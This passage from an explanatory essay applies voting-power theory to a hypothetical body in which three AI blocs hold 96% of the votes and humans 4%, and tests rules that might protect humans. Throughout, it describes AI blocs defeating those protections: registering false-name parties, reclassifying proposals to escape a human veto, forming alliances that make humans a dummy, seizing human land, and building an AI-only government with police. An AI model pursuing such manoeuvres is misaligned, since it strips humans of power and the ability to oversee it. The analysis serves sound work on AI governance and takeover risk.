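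The blocs have 96 votes together, so nothing can pass without humans if the quota is 97 or more. Only a quota that high guarantees humans power however the votes are divided among the blocs.

### A veto

The rules could give only humans a veto by requiring a simple majority that includes them. Humans would then have a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 and each of the three equal blocs 1/4. The veto would hold however the weights changed, even if the human share fell to zero.

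Fewer proposals pass under rules that give a small party power. If all parties vote at random, half of all proposals pass under a simple majority, a quarter pass if humans have a veto, and one in 16 passes under unanimity. A party with a veto can also demand something in return for its consent, as the veto player did in the Nottingham bargaining experiment.

Unanimity may reduce the AI blocs' power less than these figures suggest. *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2006) examines what happens when some members of a body that requires unanimity agree to vote together as their majority decides. Everyone gains influence, and the members outside the alliance gain the most. If our three AI blocs made such a pact, each would have a measure of 1/4 instead of 1/8, and humans would have 1/2. A proposal would then need the support of humans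 and two of the three blocs, as if only humans had a veto.

A veto protects humans only against actions that need a vote. If AI blocs can build factories or expand their computing power without asking anyone, humans may become weaker relative to them every year without ever having a proposal to block. The blocs might accept a veto more readily if it covered only a few subjects, such as human territory. But someone must then decide which proposals fall under it. If an ordinary majority decides, two blocs can classify taking farmland for data centres as an energy measure and so avoid the veto.

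A human veto also depends on the AI blocs respecting it. Luxembourg's informal veto after 1966 lasted only as long as the other governments respected it. If humans controlled the power supply to the data centres, they could back up their veto without relying on the blocs' goodwill, but only until the blocs built their own power stations.

### Counting parties as well as votes

A double majority requires both a share of the weight and a minimum number of parties, as in the 1958 Council's rule of 12 votes from at least four states. Suppose a proposal needs more than half of the weight and three of the four parties. Two AI blocs have 64 votes but are only two parties, so they need either the third bloc or humans. Humans are pivotal when they join any of the three pairs of blocs. These pairs are 3 of the 8 coalitions humans could join, so humans score 3/8, the same as each AI bloc.

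With the original weights, this rule has the same effect as a two-thirds quota, but it is much more robust to changes in the weights. The two largest of three AI blocs always have at least 64 votes between them, however unequal the blocs are, so they meet the weight condition and need one more party. Humans therefore have some power even if one bloc alone has a majority of the weight.

The rule's weakness is that it depends on what counts as a party. Suppose one AI bloc registers as two parties with 16 votes each, which always vote together. This bloc and either of the others now have 64 votes and three parties between them, so they no longer need humans. Humans are now pivotal only when the two undivided blocs vote yes and the divided one votes no, so their measure falls from 3/8 to 1/8. If a second bloc also splits, every pair of blocs meets both conditions and humans are a dummy.

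The first bloc to split has a strong incentive to do so, because its measure rises from 3/8 to 5/8. Only the humans lose power; the other two blocs stay at 3/8, so they have little reason to object.

The table compares the human Banzhaf measure under the three rules:

| AI blocs | Two thirds of the weight | Simple majority including humans | Simple majority and three parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 32, 32 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
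| 36, 36, 24 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 60, 20, 16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 32, 32, 32, one registered as two parties | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 32, 32, 32, two registered as two parties each | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0 |

### Parties with false names

Aziz and colleagues call this kind of split a false-name manipulation. They study votes decided only by a quota, where splitting does much less harm. If a bloc splits but its halves always vote together, the same coalitions win as before. If the halves vote independently, they are pivotal for twice as many coalitions in total as the bloc was, but there are also twice as many coalitions to count, so their Banzhaf measures add up to the bloc's original measure.

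A split can still change a party's share of the total power, which matters if the parties divide money in proportion to a power index. When three equal parties must all agree, each has a third of the power. If one of them splits in two and all four must agree, its two halves together have half the power. But in [5; 2, 2, 2], where all three parties are also needed, splitting one party into 1 and 1 lowers its share on the Banzhaf index from a third to a quarter, because the others can now win with either half. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a party's share on either index.

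Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz find in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that when several large parties can split at once into any number of identities, their combined Shapley-Shubik index never exceeds twice their share of the weight. This limit is useful when the large parties hold a small part of the total weight. It doesn't protect humans with 4% of the weight, because twice the AI blocs' 96% is more than 100% of the power.

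Aziz and colleagues show that in a vote with only a quota, working out whether a party would gain power by splitting can be as hard as the partition problem. A head count removes this obstacle, because every extra registration adds a party to the count. Aziz and colleagues also consider false names practically impossible to detect in open, anonymous settings such as the internet. AI systems would make detection harder still, since a developer can copy a model at little cost and there is no agreed way to tell where one system ends and another begins. In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib discusses how to tell AIs apart as one of the problems with giving them rights.

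One possible remedy is to require three quarters of all registered parties instead of a fixed number. Humans then keep some power if one bloc registers as two, three or four parties, but they become a dummy if it registers as five. If humans alone registered as two parties, a proposal would need four of the five, and the three AI blocs could no longer win without them. But a rule that rewards splitting would probably set off a race to register, which humans would likely lose to systems that can copy themselves.

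A minimum size for each party would stop the race, but a minimum of 5% would also exclude humans. A fixed list of members is safer. The 1957 treaty named the six states, so France could not have counted as two by dividing its delegation. A list that named humans and three AI blocs would work the same way until a bloc broke up or a new one appeared. The members would then have to decide whom to admit, and the admission rule would need its own safeguard.

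### Joining an alliance

Humans could also keep the main rule and form an alliance with other parties, agreeing to vote together. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) prove in *Annexations and Alliances* that the calculation used for the Benelux bloc holds for every alliance. A member's power is its power inside the alliance multiplied by the alliance's power in the main vote. This works because the first depends only on votes inside the alliance and the second only on votes outside it.

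Humans therefore gain nothing by allying only with other powerless parties. An alliance made up only of dummies is itself a dummy, for the same reason that humanity is a dummy when every human group is one. To gain power, humans need at least one partner that already has power and is willing to share it.

Felsenthal and Machover show that an alliance of two parties never makes both of them more powerful. If humans join one of the three equal AI blocs, the pair has 36 votes and a voting power of 1/2, the same as the bloc had alone. If both must agree on a position, each has a power of 1/4, so the bloc loses half of its power. If the bloc decides alone, it keeps its power of 1/2 and humans still have none.

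Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2007), in *On the Voting Power of an Alliance*, suggest that an alliance could use a random procedure instead of an internal vote, which allows finer divisions of power. For example, humans might choose the pair's position one time in ten, which would give them a measure of 0.05 and leave the bloc with 0.45. The bloc would give up only a little power, but it would still need a reason to do so.

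Humans could gain power by allying with two of the AI blocs, but the blocs would gain nothing by including them. Together the three parties have 68 votes and control every decision, and if they settle their position by majority, each has a measure of 1/2. The two blocs each had 1/2 before, so they lose no influence over whether proposals pass, but they would also have 1/2 each in a pact without humans. If the parties are dividing resources, the blocs would do better without humans, since each could expect half of the prize instead of a third.

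In some cases the stronger partners do gain. Felsenthal and Machover's 2006 paper gives an example in which two parties have 25% of the votes each, three have 15% each and one has 5%, with a quota of 65%. The smallest party is a dummy, and the three middle parties each have a voting power of 3/16. If these four form an alliance that needs three of its members to agree, each has a voting power of 9/32, so the dummy and its partners all gain. But the middle parties would do better still if they expelled the dummy, because an alliance of three would give each of them 3/8.

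Another of their examples has five parties with 2 votes each, a dummy with 1 vote and a quota of 10. The dummy forms an alliance with four of the larger parties, which would not gain by expelling it. But any of the four would gain by leaving the alliance, and the remaining three would then gain by expelling the dummy.

Members of an alliance also have to keep their promises when they lose its internal vote. Feix and colleagues describe a five-member committee in which three members always vote as the majority of the three decides. One of the three may be outvoted by its allies while both outsiders agree with it. It could then break the pact and win by three votes to two, but it has to resist because the pact helps it more often than not. An AI bloc outvoted by humans inside an alliance would face the same temptation with much more at stake.

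There is little evidence that real parties choose allies this way. Felsenthal and Machover re-examined 77 government coalitions and found only seven in which no member had less power than it would have had without an alliance. They conclude that voting power plays no significant part in how governments form, though it might matter more in international organisations or company boards, where nobody has to form an alliance.

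AI blocs can also undo a head count by forming alliances, without using any false names. Suppose four AI blocs have 24% each, and proposals need the support of four of the five parties. Humans have a measure of 1/4. If three of the blocs agree to vote as their majority decides, each of the three has 3/8 and humans still have 1/4. If the fourth bloc joins and the alliance needs three of its four members to agree, the first three stay at 3/8 each, but humans become a dummy. Felsenthal and Machover discuss this case for five equal voters, and observe that four of them would choose the larger alliance if they felt vindictive towards the fifth. Hostile AI blocs could therefore shut humans out without losing any voting power themselves.

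### Keeping the right to propose

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, where nobody can amend an offer, a guaranteed turn at making proposals gives even a dummy a share of what the parties divide and reduces the others' shares only slightly.

This right is less robust than a veto. If one bloc gains a majority by itself, it can reject every offer until its own turn. If the prize keeps its full value after failed votes, the bloc ends up with all of it and the human turn is worthless. If the prize loses a tenth of its value after each failed vote, humans with one turn in four can expect about 8%.

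Someone also has to run the draw and put the human proposal to a vote. If the blocs control the agenda, they can delay the proposal or pass a rival plan first. An independent chair would help, but only if the blocs obeyed the chair even when they had the most to gain from disobeying.

### Taking matters out of the vote

A dummy party can still be secure if the others may not vote on the things it needs most. Some constitutions protect property or personal rights from ordinary majorities in this way. Under such a rule, humans could keep their land, savings and bodily safety even if they never won a vote.

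Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that humans protect themselves from violent conflict with AIs whose goals differ from theirs by giving those AIs legal rights. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They argue that a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the one some animals have, would change little, and that AIs would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed.

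Contracts matter most in this argument because they let both sides gain. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the article on the LessWrong forum, contrasts them with a bare promise not to attack, which requires a sacrifice from the side that keeps it and could fail after a slight change in the balance of power. If AIs can trade with humans and keep the property they earn, they lose future income by attacking. Salib and Goldstein's commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, compares these contract and property rights to those of companies and states, which also have conflicting goals but trade more than they fight.

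An AI bloc has a selfish reason to respect human property rights only while trade with humans is worth more to it than seizing their property. Suppose the bloc earns 1 unit a year from this trade and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so that all its future trade is worth 10 units. If it could seize human property for a net gain of 8, it would do better to keep trading. But if human work became half as useful to it, trade would be worth only 5, and it would gain more by seizing the property, even though humans' rights hadn't changed.

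Weaker parties can often still trade, because the stronger party has better uses for its own time. But trade may not be enough to protect humans if an AI bloc could use their land and energy to produce more than it could buy from them. The case for contract rights is therefore strongest while AIs and humans have roughly equal abilities, which is the situation Salib and Goldstein write about.

A list of protected rights also needs a rule for amending it. If an ordinary majority can amend the list, two of our three blocs can remove human property from it and then vote to take the property. An amendment rule of three quarters would require all three blocs to agree. Humans would still be a dummy, but they would be safe as long as one bloc objected. Only a quota of 97 or an explicit veto would let humans block an amendment themselves.

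### Who would enforce the rules

Nassau County's small towns relied on courts with authority over the county board. If AI blocs held 96% of the world's usable power, no outside court could force them to obey, so only the blocs themselves could enforce the rules.

The three AI blocs might have good reasons to protect humans. Each bloc has to fear that the other two will combine against it, so all three could want firm property rules and a high quota for changing them. Those rules would also protect humans if they covered every party. A bloc that helped rob humans would also show the other blocs that it breaks agreements when it can, and it would have to keep dealing with partners who had shown the same.

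But the blocs could write rules that cover only themselves. Goldstein describes how AIs might build a government, beginning with strikes and shared research, then making decisions by online polls, and finally paying for police forces that protect AIs from humans and other AIs. Such a government could settle disputes between AIs fairly and give humans no standing. A bloc could then take human land while keeping every promise to other AIs, and those AIs would have no reason to trust it less.

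Goldstein also points out that limits on war usually depend on things both sides have. Two countries can agree to spare each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory. He suggests giving AI systems physical territory so that the two sides have more in common. The same difficulty applies to rules among AI blocs. The blocs would all want to protect data centres and computer code, but none would itself need a rule about clean air or farmland.

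Whether other blocs would defend humans also depends on the weights. With three blocs at 32% each, a bloc that seized the humans' 4% would have 36%. Any two blocs could still win, so the other two would keep their voting power and have little reason to intervene. With two blocs at 48% each, the seizure would give one bloc 52% and leave the other with no voting power, so the threatened bloc would have to defend humans to protect itself.

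Even this protection would fail if the two blocs agreed to take 2% each, which would leave them level at 50%, with neither able to win without the other. Each would have to trust the other to stop at 2%, because a bloc that took slightly more would have a majority. Humans would be safer if the blocs could not verify what each had taken, but the blocs would want better monitoring for their own treaties, and it would also let them verify each other's shares.
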